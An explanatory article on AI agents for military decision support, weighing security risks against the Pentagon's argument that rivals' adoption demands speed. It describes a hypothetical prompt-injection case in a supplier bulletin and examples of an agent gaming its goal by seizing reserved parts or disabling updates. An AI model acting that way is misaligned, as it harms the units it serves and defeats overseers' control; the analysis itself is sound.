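# AI agents for decision support in military and intelligence agencies: weighing capability against security

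## What an AI agent for decision support is, and what can go wrong with it

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) connected to tools, data and memory so that it can pursue a goal over several steps without a prompt for each step. Decision-support software informs or proposes a decision that a person still has to make. Armed forces have used such software for decades, but building it around agents is recent. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a survey sponsored by the US Department of Defense, dates wide interest in the term to about December 2024. The most notable project it found was Thunderforge, for which the company Scale AI won a contract in March 2025. Thunderforge's software is supposed to help planning staffs digest information, draft several plans and test them in simulated wargames.

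The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, launched an AI strategy with seven flagship projects in January 2026. One of them, Agent Network, covers agents for everything from campaign planning to the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it), according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Agents are attractive because they work fast and can get through more material than any staff could read. The three risks are that secret data reaches people not cleared to see it, that the software does things nobody asked for, and that people die because of a plan based on a mistake.

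### How an agent works

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, defines an AI agent as a model combined with "scaffolding", ordinary software that equips the model with tools. The philosopher Davidovic describes the resulting cycle in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026). The model takes in the situation and the operator's intent, plans steps, calls a tool, assesses the result, and repeats the cycle if it has not reached the goal.

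Suppose, for example, that an army headquarters has ten days to move a brigade to a port. Its planning staff has an agent with access to maintenance records, supply records and the deployment files that show where each unit is. An officer types in the goal and asks for three courses of action, the military's term for candidate plans put to a commander. The model first writes a plan to find out how many trucks run, how much fuel there is and which roads are free. Then it writes a tool call, a line of text in a fixed format, which the scaffolding detects and runs as a query on the maintenance database. The result, returned as text, is that 61 of 90 trucks are fit for use. The scaffolding adds this to everything the model has received so far, and the model writes its next step, a query about spare parts for the other 29. After perhaps forty steps, without further prompting from anyone, the agent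 gives the officer three drafts and a recommendation.

Given the same request, a chatbot would only write an answer from whatever the officer had pasted in. NIST's inquiry makes the same distinction, leaving out chatbots and document-search systems that do not act autonomously and concentrating on systems whose actions cause lasting changes outside themselves. In practice the distinction is blurry. Friar and Payne treat being an agent as a matter of degree. In their view, a system is more of an agent the more complex its goal and surroundings are, and the more it adapts and works independently.

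Another difference is that programmers of older decision-support software had to decide in advance what mattered, such as something crossing a perimeter or a battery running low. In Davidovic's example, a commander says in the middle of an operation that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks, a situation nobody had coded for. An agent can take that sentence as its goal and search all the available sensors for, say, a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes. This is a forecast based on how agents are built. Her model for such a system is Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform, though she notes that there is no public evidence that it uses language-model agents. One advantage of the older software's rigidity was that an engineer could read the rule that sent a question to a human, whereas an agent's model has to interpret even an explicit rule about when to consult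 someone.

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets with no further action by an operator, whereas a decision-support agent only makes proposals. They differ more in permissions than in technology, since the same loop with different tools could do either job. US Army Cyber Command has a programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, for agents that would enter an enemy's network, copy themselves onto nearby devices, disable targets there and then erase themselves, all with minimal human oversight. Help Net Security bases this account on contractor documents that The Intercept uncovered, and it is not publicly known whether a working tool exists. Such an agent would be a weapon, but its underlying design would differ little from that of a planning staff's assistant.

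### Support that acts

Much of what the military calls decision support involves taking action. In *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2024, Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, two military fellows at Harvard, described the planning agents they wanted. The agents would forecast shortages of fuel and munitions and help set priorities on the joint target list. Once a commander had chosen a plan, they would also write and send all the resulting orders. Farnell and Coffey expected this to save hundreds of working hours in every planning cycle, but they cited no trial to support the figure and conceded that much about the risks remained unknown.

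How much of this an agent does alone is a setting that a headquarters can change without buying new software. At Army Cyber Command, a governance board decides which tasks agents may do unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October 2026 that humans still checked all the work. He also described a plan to give the agents more freedom as they prove themselves (MeriTalk, 2026, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*).

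Even an agent with no permission to send anything shapes the decision. If the planning staff's agent works through a dozen ways to reach the port and presents three, the commander chooses among those three. Davidovic's main argument builds on this influence. Merging and interpreting the data often explains why a force struck one target and spared another, so if an agent does that part, the human who approves the result contributes little that could explain or justify it. She doesn't think human testing beforehand or monitoring during use solves this, because testing is too remote from any particular outcome and monitoring at an agent's pace would require another agent.

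Commanders have always chosen among options that staff officers drafted and filtered, so her conclusion depends on whether people question an agent's filtering less than they would a staff officer's. Some evidence suggests that they do. Defense One (2026) cites researchers at Wharton, the business school, who found that users of language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied on them even when they knew them to be wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". An older term, "automation bias", describes the related tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that language models can make this bias worse, because they present wrong information confidently and fabricate reasons for it.

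### Classification and authorisation

Governments grade secrets by the damage their release could do. The United States has three grades, confidential, secret and top secret, and a separate category, controlled unclassified information, for material that is sensitive but not classified. A clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a certain grade, but the need-to-know rule limits them to what their job requires, so two officers with identical clearances may have no right to read each other's files. A data spill occurs when classified or controlled information reaches a system or person not authorised to hold it.

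The Pentagon also grades cloud services by impact level, with level 5 covering controlled unclassified information and level 6 covering secret information. Before a system runs on a network, a named official must accept its security risk, a decision known as an authorisation to operate. Impact levels and authorisations apply to a system as a whole. An agent on a level 6 service may properly hold secret files, but the level does not determine which of the officers using the agent need to know what is in each file.

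### Three routes to harm

Suppose every permission in the planning staff's system is set correctly. An officer asks the agent which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next sixty days. The agent combines repair backlogs, late deliveries and deployment dates into a one-page list of the brigade's weak points. No file contained that list, and it would be more useful to an enemy than any of the files. The agent saves the page where it saves all its drafts, in a folder that contractors and allied liaison officers can open. This is a data spill, even though nobody broke in and none of the original files left their proper folders.

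MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports the core of this case, which Garrett Lee, a sales executive in Broadcom's security business, presented at a conference in November 2026. The case is hypothetical, and Lee has security products to sell. But even before AI, a compilation of harmless facts could deserve a higher classification than any one of them, and an agent now makes such compilations in seconds for anyone who asks.

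An enemy can also cause a spill on purpose through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. For example, an enemy could hide a sentence in a supplier's repair bulletin telling the agent to attach its latest readiness list to its next parts order. The attack is possible because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text. Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn of prompt injection in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, and point out that every outside source an agent consults gives attackers another way in.

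Intelligence agencies fear spills more than most organisations do, because a spill can destroy their means of gathering information as well as reveal what they have gathered. These means, known as sources and methods, include informants, tapped cables and the true sharpness of a satellite's pictures. A foreign ministry that reads a summary of a conversation among four people can work out who talked, or which telephone is unsafe. The agency cannot undo the damage, because its informant may already be in prison or dead, and the ministry will have changed its telephones. Analysts remove such clues before they pass a report on, but an agent that summarises raw reports can put a clue back by combining two documents that each left out a different half of it.

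An agent can cause an unintended effect, an action or result that neither the operator nor the commander asked for, without any enemy involvement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. Engineers call this specification gaming, where the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. Suppose an officer on the planning staff tells the agent to clear up the supply shortages in the preferred plan. The agent has permission to send transfer requests to depots because the staff uses it for routine orders. It finds the missing parts in a stock reserved for an air-defence battalion on alert, and requests them. The depot ships the parts because the request is correctly formatted and comes from the headquarters' account. The plan no longer has a shortage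 and the log records an ordinary transaction, but the battalion has lost its reserved parts and finds out only when a radar breaks down.

People can die even if the agent sends nothing. One of its proposed courses of action has artillery fire on a wood beside the road to the port. The deployment file shows no friendly troops in the wood, but the file is six hours old and a company has since moved in. The agent's draft describes the wood as clear and cites the file. An officer short of time checks the draft against the same file, finds that they match, and passes the plan to the commander, who approves it. Automation bias is only part of the problem, because the officer did check the agent's work but would have had to question the file itself to catch the error.

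Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open sources, including a ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to write the finding up as an intelligence report. Troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials rechecked the intelligence. CNN broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Its sources were unnamed, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The analyst carried the chatbot's error into the report, but an agent could go from manifest to finished report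 by itself. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was commercial. If it was, and ran outside the government's networks, the analyst also caused a data spill.

A missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children, is much weaker evidence about AI. The US military reportedly used AI to select targets on a large scale in that war. But investigators found that people had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that systems had not exchanged data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report. Neither finding shows that an AI system made an error.

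### What access and autonomy cost

An agent connected to all of those systems might have found the note. That is the best argument for giving agents more access. When NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents, it made the same argument in general terms, saying that agents' ability to work with external systems and internal data limits how useful they are. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

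Their remedy is least privilege, which means giving a user or agent only the access its task needs. In the planning staff, every way of applying it has a drawback. Without the deployment files, the agent cannot compile a list of the brigade's weak points, but it also cannot notice that a plan relies on trucks in another country. If it cannot send requests, it cannot cause a depot to ship the wrong parts, but a clerk has to type every order by hand. Having an officer approve each of the forty steps uses up most of the time the agent was supposed to save, but an officer who approves only the final draft never sees the steps where a mistake came in. A headquarters can set an agent's access, which mostly determines how much it can leak, separately from its autonomy, which determines how far a mistake spreads before anyone notices it. Restricting either one makes the agent less useful.

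The five countries' agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the planning staff's agent. One of these agencies, the US National Security Agency, is part of the Pentagon, whose January 2026 strategy calls for giving three million staff advanced AI tools "at all classification levels", as The Indian Express reports.

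## The argument that rivals' adoption forces deployment

The Pentagon is going further than the five countries' agencies advise because its leaders believe they are in a race. The Department of War (2026) turned that belief into policy on 9 January, when Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders its AI strategy as a memorandum. Military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, he wrote, "and therefore speed wins". Set out in steps, the argument is:

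1. Rivals are adopting AI agents.
2. Agents speed up military decisions.
3. The side that decides faster wins.
4. A force that adopts late cannot make up the lost time.
5. So a force should deploy agents now, flaws included, and fix them in use.

In his memorandum, Hegseth concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI system is imperfectly aligned when what it does differs from what the people responsible for it want, as when an agent takes an air-defence battalion's spare parts to tidy up a plan. The memorandum's public text gives no estimate of either risk and names no rival. Much of it consists of orders to move faster, including requirements for monthly reports on the speed of deployment, new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and a board that can waive rules delaying security approval.

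Hegseth uses "speed" to mean both how fast a force acts against an enemy and how fast the department gets new software to its staff. Deploying software quickly helps win a war only if the software makes the force faster or better in some other way.

Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, made a narrower version of the argument at a conference in October 2026. He said the Army could not hold back "because of potential fears", since hostile actors would use the technology whatever rules America adopted (MeriTalk, 2026). He was talking about cyber operations, where the argument is strongest. An attacker's agent can try one weakness after another without stopping, and a defender who needs an officer's approval before blocking each attempt will probably lose. The Army is therefore funding Project Griffin, an agent meant to detect intruders on Army networks and act against them within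 limits that human operators set.

The Army had already discussed this kind of defence with the companies that might supply it. In April, executives from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and other firms joined officials for a tabletop exercise about an imaginary Indo-Pacific crisis in which agents fended off continuous cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Such an exercise can show what people expect agents to do, but it doesn't test how well they do it.

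How far rivals are adopting agents is a matter for the public record. The other premises could fail even if every rival were.

### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when competition should make people careless. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

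A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much capability counts compared with recklessness. If µ is 2, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

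Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore zero if µ is at least en. Otherwise it is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with more rivals or more enmity.

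If each team knows its own capability c but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, so a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. If all the capabilities are public, what matters is the gap Δ between the top two teams. The leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, again up to 1, which is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake. With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

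| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors had not expected knowledge of capabilities to make the race more dangerous. It doesn't always do so. When µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams run a 42% risk if capabilities are public and a 56% risk if each team knows only its own.

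Hegseth wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries. In this model, when capabilities are public, the leader has reason to take more care because it can do so and still stay ahead. Hegseth could reply that he doesn't know exactly how big the lead is, or that a lead in technology guarantees nothing.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for both. In its two-state model, each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. State 1 wins with probability exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

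Decisive races, in which a small lead is enough to win, are generally more dangerous because states are more tempted to cut precautions. Knowing a rival's position can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut precautions sharply when they learn they are level. In the case that Emery-Xu and his co-authors plotted, with enmity at 0.9, openness made the race safer when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. They also found that, if autocracies mind disasters less, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

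Emery-Xu and colleagues' main historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production but kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model well, but they chose it as an illustration, and they concede that decisiveness is hard to measure.

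People in a laboratory behave somewhat as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But they were playing a game with no lives at stake. Even in theory, falling behind doesn't necessarily produce recklessness. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a state that is behind will wait until it catches up before using a risky technology if its rivals are only moderately hostile or the state isn't very capable.

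Unlike the technologies in these models, planning agents don't produce a single winner, because every army can run its own for years. Emery-Xu and his co-authors have a variant in which the loser's precautions also matter. The danger is greater there than in their basic model, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care. On the other hand, a leaked list of a brigade's weak points mostly hurts the brigade's own side. A state that would be unharmed by its rival's disaster has less to gain from beating that rival, so it should be more careful than the models predict. This doesn't apply to a mistake that starts a war, which hurts everyone.

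The prize in decision support is also smaller. Emery-Xu and his co-authors point out that states have little reason to cut corners on a next-generation tank or fighter jet, because they lose little by coming second. At the other extreme, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. If coming second seems like an infinite loss, both players race however large the shared catastrophe might be. Hegseth's ranking of the two risks would be easy to justify for a prize that large, but it is harder to justify for software that saves a planning staff a few days.

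### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself to be safer can make other states less safe, and they may arm in response. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, thinks it describes military competition in AI better than "arms race" does. He takes the definition from a 1978 article by Robert Jervis and adds a correction by Charles Glaser, who noted that making a rival less secure isn't obviously bad, since it can deter the rival from attacking. The problem arises if the rival reacts by catching up, because both sides have then spent money and neither is safer.

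Both sides can even end up worse off than before. In Scharre's example, each side automates more of its operations to keep pace with the other, until the fighting runs faster than commanders can follow and political leaders can't stop it. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines turned out to make decisions, even bad ones, faster than people working with machines.

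The argument has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Each government does better by deploying agents whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither deployed them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing in this form, then objects that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, a government can't treat its rival's choice as fixed when making its own.

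Software makes the dilemma worse because it is difficult to count. A satellite can photograph a shipyard, but it can't show how many agents a headquarters runs or what permissions they have. Rivals have to judge by budgets, speeches and published strategies, and a Chinese planner who reads Hegseth's memorandum will see good reason to hurry. Arbel and Tokson (2026) suggest in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that talk of a race may create one in this way. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't point to any Chinese decision that American statements caused.

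The dilemma doesn't justify inaction. If a rival will adopt agents anyway, restraint only gives it an advantage, and Glaser argues that competing is sometimes the best policy even when the other side will respond. Scharre doesn't want the United States to stop competing either. He wants it to test its systems properly, show others that it does so, and stop announcing an arms race.

### How much delay is hardening worth?

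A simple calculation shows how a headquarters might decide how long to spend on securing an agent. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose a sound agent adds g to the chance that an operation succeeds, and a compromised one, which an enemy is reading or steering, subtracts h. If s is the probability of compromise, the agent's value is

g(1 − s) − hs

and this is positive only when s is below g/(g + h). With g = 0.05 and h = 0.30, the limit is 0.05/0.35, or about 14%. An agent with a 12% chance of compromise is just worth deploying, since 0.05 × 0.88 − 0.30 × 0.12 comes to 0.008, less than one percentage point.

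Suppose that the staff can harden the agent by restricting its access, filtering what it reads and having friendly hackers attack it. Hardening cuts s from 0.12 to 0.02 and raises the agent's value from 0.008 to 0.043, but the staff has to work without an agent until it is finished. If hardening takes up a fraction d of the period in which the agent would be useful, the agent's value over the whole period is (1 − d) × 0.043. Hardening first is better than deploying at once as long as d is below 1 − 0.008/0.043, which is 81%. The staff could spend eight days on hardening in a ten-day operation, or more than nine months in a year-long campaign.

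If rivals have agents, a staff without one may be at a greater disadvantage, so let g rise to 0.10. Deploying at once is now worth 0.052 and the hardened agent 0.092. The limit on delay falls sharply, to 43%, or about five months of the year. Hardening the agent first is still better if the staff can finish within that time. The hardened agent's advantage over the unhardened one grows slightly, from 0.035 to 0.040. With the other numbers unchanged, the limit on delay never falls below about 10% of the period, however large g becomes.

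The same arithmetic supports part of Hegseth's case. When g doubles, the highest acceptable chance of compromise rises from 14% to 25%, so an agent with a 20% chance is now worth having, when before it was worse than no agent. And if hardening would take longer than the period itself, the staff has to choose between a flawed agent and none. This can easily happen when paperwork is added to the technical work, because a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

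The model omits many factors, and some of them favour deploying sooner. Hardening usually makes an agent less useful. If it reduces g from 0.05 to 0.04, the limit on delay drops from 81% to 76%. Use in the field may also make an agent safer. If staff finding and fixing faults as they work would alone lower s steadily from 0.12 to 0.02 during the period, the limit is 41%. With g at 0.10 as well, it is 22%, or about eleven weeks of a year.

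Other omissions, if corrected, would favour caution. The model treats s as fixed, although an enemy will put more effort into attacking an agent that matters more. It considers only one headquarters, but if a hundred run the same AI model, a single successful trick could compromise all of them at once. It also counts only harm during the period, which leaves out lasting losses such as the death of an informant whose name leaks. It ignores civilian deaths unless they affect the operation's success, as well as rivals' reactions to the deployment. A staff could also avoid much of what it would lose by waiting if it used a restricted agent on unclassified supply data while hardening the full one.

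The values of g, h and s are the biggest uncertainty. A headquarters can time a task with and without an agent, but it can't infer from those times how much the agent adds to the chance of winning. It also can't observe how often a foreign intelligence service will succeed.

### Testing the premises

Scharre objects to the phrase "arms race" based on Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormal growth in military spending on both sides. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year and growth in arms races above 10%, sometimes as high as 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1% and called the contest between America and China an "adoption competition".

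Defenders of the memorandum can accept all of this, because their argument depends on rivals gaining something by adopting agents, whether or not the spending meets Wallace's threshold. Budget shares are also a poor measure of a technology that private companies mostly fund, though Scharre replies that most of this private money doesn't go into weapons.

The evidence that agents save time comes mainly from people who build them. According to MeriTalk, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, said that an agent his team made with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut the time for a type of incident report from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a targeting tool that is supposed to be even faster. These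 figures don't show whether the results were as good as before.

Saving time helps win battles only where time was the constraint. Scharre told Rodriguez that physical warfare depends on logistics, while cyber operations already run at machine speed. A brigade that needs ten days to reach a port gains little from having its plan two days earlier, unless the plan is better or the enemy's next move makes it obsolete. Two minutes could decide the outcome of an automated attack on a network. Pugh therefore has a stronger case than Hegseth, who applies the same rule to all the department's work.

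Speed can also remove the chance to notice a mistake. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. This happened even though the Patriot had been tested for decades and did one narrow job. Kane and Chaudhry cite a Defense Science Board task force, which found that operators had no way to question the system's output once its assumptions stopped holding. A missile crew may have to accept some of this danger because there is no time for discussion when a missile is incoming, but a planning staff usually has time.

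Arbel and Tokson dispute the premise that a force can't recover lost time. They argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and on skills that engineers can't easily write down.

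There are two good replies. The first is that a war can start before a late adopter has caught up, even if the longer competition has no end point. The second is that copying a model is much easier than learning to use it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked at the Pentagon, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the countries that benefit most from a military innovation are those with the money and organisational capacity to adopt it, which aren't necessarily the ones that invented it. The Modern War Institute at West Point applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that because ideas cross borders freely, the advantage goes to whoever has the computing power, the skilled people and an organisation able to use them. Armed forces build that organisational capacity partly through practice, and a late starter has had less practice.

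But if organisational barriers are the bottleneck, skipping security work saves less time than Hegseth's argument assumes. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as its case. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes the American gap as institutional rather than technological. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, succeeded because senior leaders fought for it and replaced old ways of working.

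The Pentagon's own record supports this. Hegseth wanted first demonstrations of his seven flagship projects within six months. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed the deadline even though it had already removed many of the rules that slowed adoption. They blame slow authorisation and shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and testing capacity. Chaudhry works on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, but both writers want wider adoption. They argue that testing helps adoption because soldiers stop using tools they don't trust.

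The staff who could do some of this checking are scarce. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Three of the ten project officials the auditors surveyed didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

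Scharre uses the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, to show that the military can take years over a project and still skip important tests. The Osprey crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

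The most serious reply to the critics is that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. A staff that lacks an agent may miss a warning in the files, send a convoy down the wrong road or take a day too long to find a trapped unit. Armed forces already trade some safety for capability. By Scharre's figures, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and nobody concludes that the forces should stop training. It would be odd to demand that software alone carry no risk. But neither side can total the deaths, because investigators can count the people killed in a crash but can rarely tell who would have lived if a headquarters had received an agent six months earlier.

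The other reply is that systems improve through use. Hegseth wants operators to have new tools and developers to get their feedback within days. Hetrick's team built its cyber agent in a tent at Fort Campbell, next to the soldiers who needed it, and learned more about their work than it could have in any laboratory. Users in the field are likely to notice if an agent is clumsy, misunderstands a form or gives answers that an experienced sergeant knows are wrong. They are much less likely to notice a compromise, because an enemy reading an agent's drafts will want it to keep working normally.

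## What public records show about rivals' use of agents

Hegseth's premise is that rivals are adopting AI agents. The fullest public evidence concerns China, because its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertise many of their purchases online. These notices show that the PLA wants software to support commanders' decisions and has paid companies to build some. They don't show which headquarters use the software or how good it is, and few contain enough detail to tell an agent from a simpler program.

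### What the PLA has tried to buy

The clearest count by task is in CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, which searched the PLA's equipment contracts from April to November 2020 for words connected with AI. It found 523 contracts and discarded 180, partly because the Chinese word for "learning" also appears in contracts for military education. The remaining 343 made up about 1.9% of the PLA's public contract awards. They included 121 for autonomous vehicles, 63 for intelligence and surveillance, and only 15, or 4%, for command and control, the category that includes decision support. Most of the 15 had vague names such as "smart management systems", but one of the clearer ones was an army order for software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions.

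CSET later compiled two larger collections, both covering 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI contracts the PLA awarded. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 requests for proposals, in which PLA units describe what they want and invite bids. Both studies define AI broadly enough to include autonomous vehicles, virtual-reality equipment and smart manufacturing. Neither gives a share for decision support, and Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task because many were vague or covered several tasks. The 4% from 2020 is still the best figure available, though it predates ChatGPT.

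The requests show what PLA units want. One unit wanted software that would tabulate past events of a certain type and predict how new ones would develop. Another wanted several large models to work together on video, speech, text and code from news and government sources. At least one request was for a system to help operational-level commanders, who run whole campaigns, plan their response to major events, which is close to what the American planning staff's agent does. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding and tracking targets, and a few concerned judging the damage after a strike.

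Many armed forces want such systems, but Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has an extra reason. Its leaders doubt their officers' judgement and hope software will compensate. If so, the PLA might adopt agents even where they save no time. Officers whose superiors distrust them may also find it harder to overrule a machine.

The PLA's AI awards are small. The 2,090 awards in McFaul and colleagues' collection that list a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, close to the 2020 average of $240,000. Many of the requests gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out prototypes and expects many to fail. The PLA published 1,249 AI awards from May to December 2024, up from 1,039 in the same months of 2023. McFaul and colleagues report this as a 16% increase, but the increase is 20% by their counts.

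### DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek released its first well-known reasoning model in January 2025, just after both collections end. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months in which the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts.

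Reuters published its own investigation at the same time, after reviewing hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Of the 2025 tenders its reporters saw, a dozen indicated the use of DeepSeek and one mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival family of models, according to the copy in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders, according to the version in Taipei Times (2025). DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions.

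A later paper by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes some of these documents in more detail. It reports that a PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, and analyse flight paths and images. Most of these are office tasks, though an analyst could use the same system to prepare a commander's briefing. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A PLA laboratory wanted 16 of Nvidia's export-controlled H100 chips for research that used both DeepSeek and Qwen to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors.

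Cheung and Lau concede that these documents are a tiny part of the total. The PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred notices that named DeepSeek would be one in 45,000. But this fraction is a poor measure of how much the PLA uses the models, because routine purchases such as fuel and boots produce repeated notices, while a unit with a suitable computer can download a DeepSeek model for free without publishing one. The notices could also exaggerate DeepSeek's importance. Cheung and Lau describe how Chinese officials celebrate the model as a political achievement, which gives a unit a reason to name it in a request even when another model would do as well.

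### From a notice to a working system

A request for proposals is good evidence that some unit wanted a system and had permission to look for one. An award shows that a company got the job, but the company may still have delivered late, badly or not at all. CSET's two collections cover the same two years and contain roughly one award for every three requests, so the 9,000 requests can't be counted as 9,000 systems. The ratio doesn't show that two-thirds of the projects failed, though, because one purchase can produce several notices and the PLA doesn't publish every award. Probasco and colleagues say they don't know whether the requests led to anything workable that the PLA adopted.

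Patents are weaker evidence of use, since an applicant doesn't have to sell or field the invention. Reuters found 35 patent filings that cited Nvidia hardware, according to The Decoder. The filings suggest which chips Chinese military researchers work with, but not which systems command posts use.

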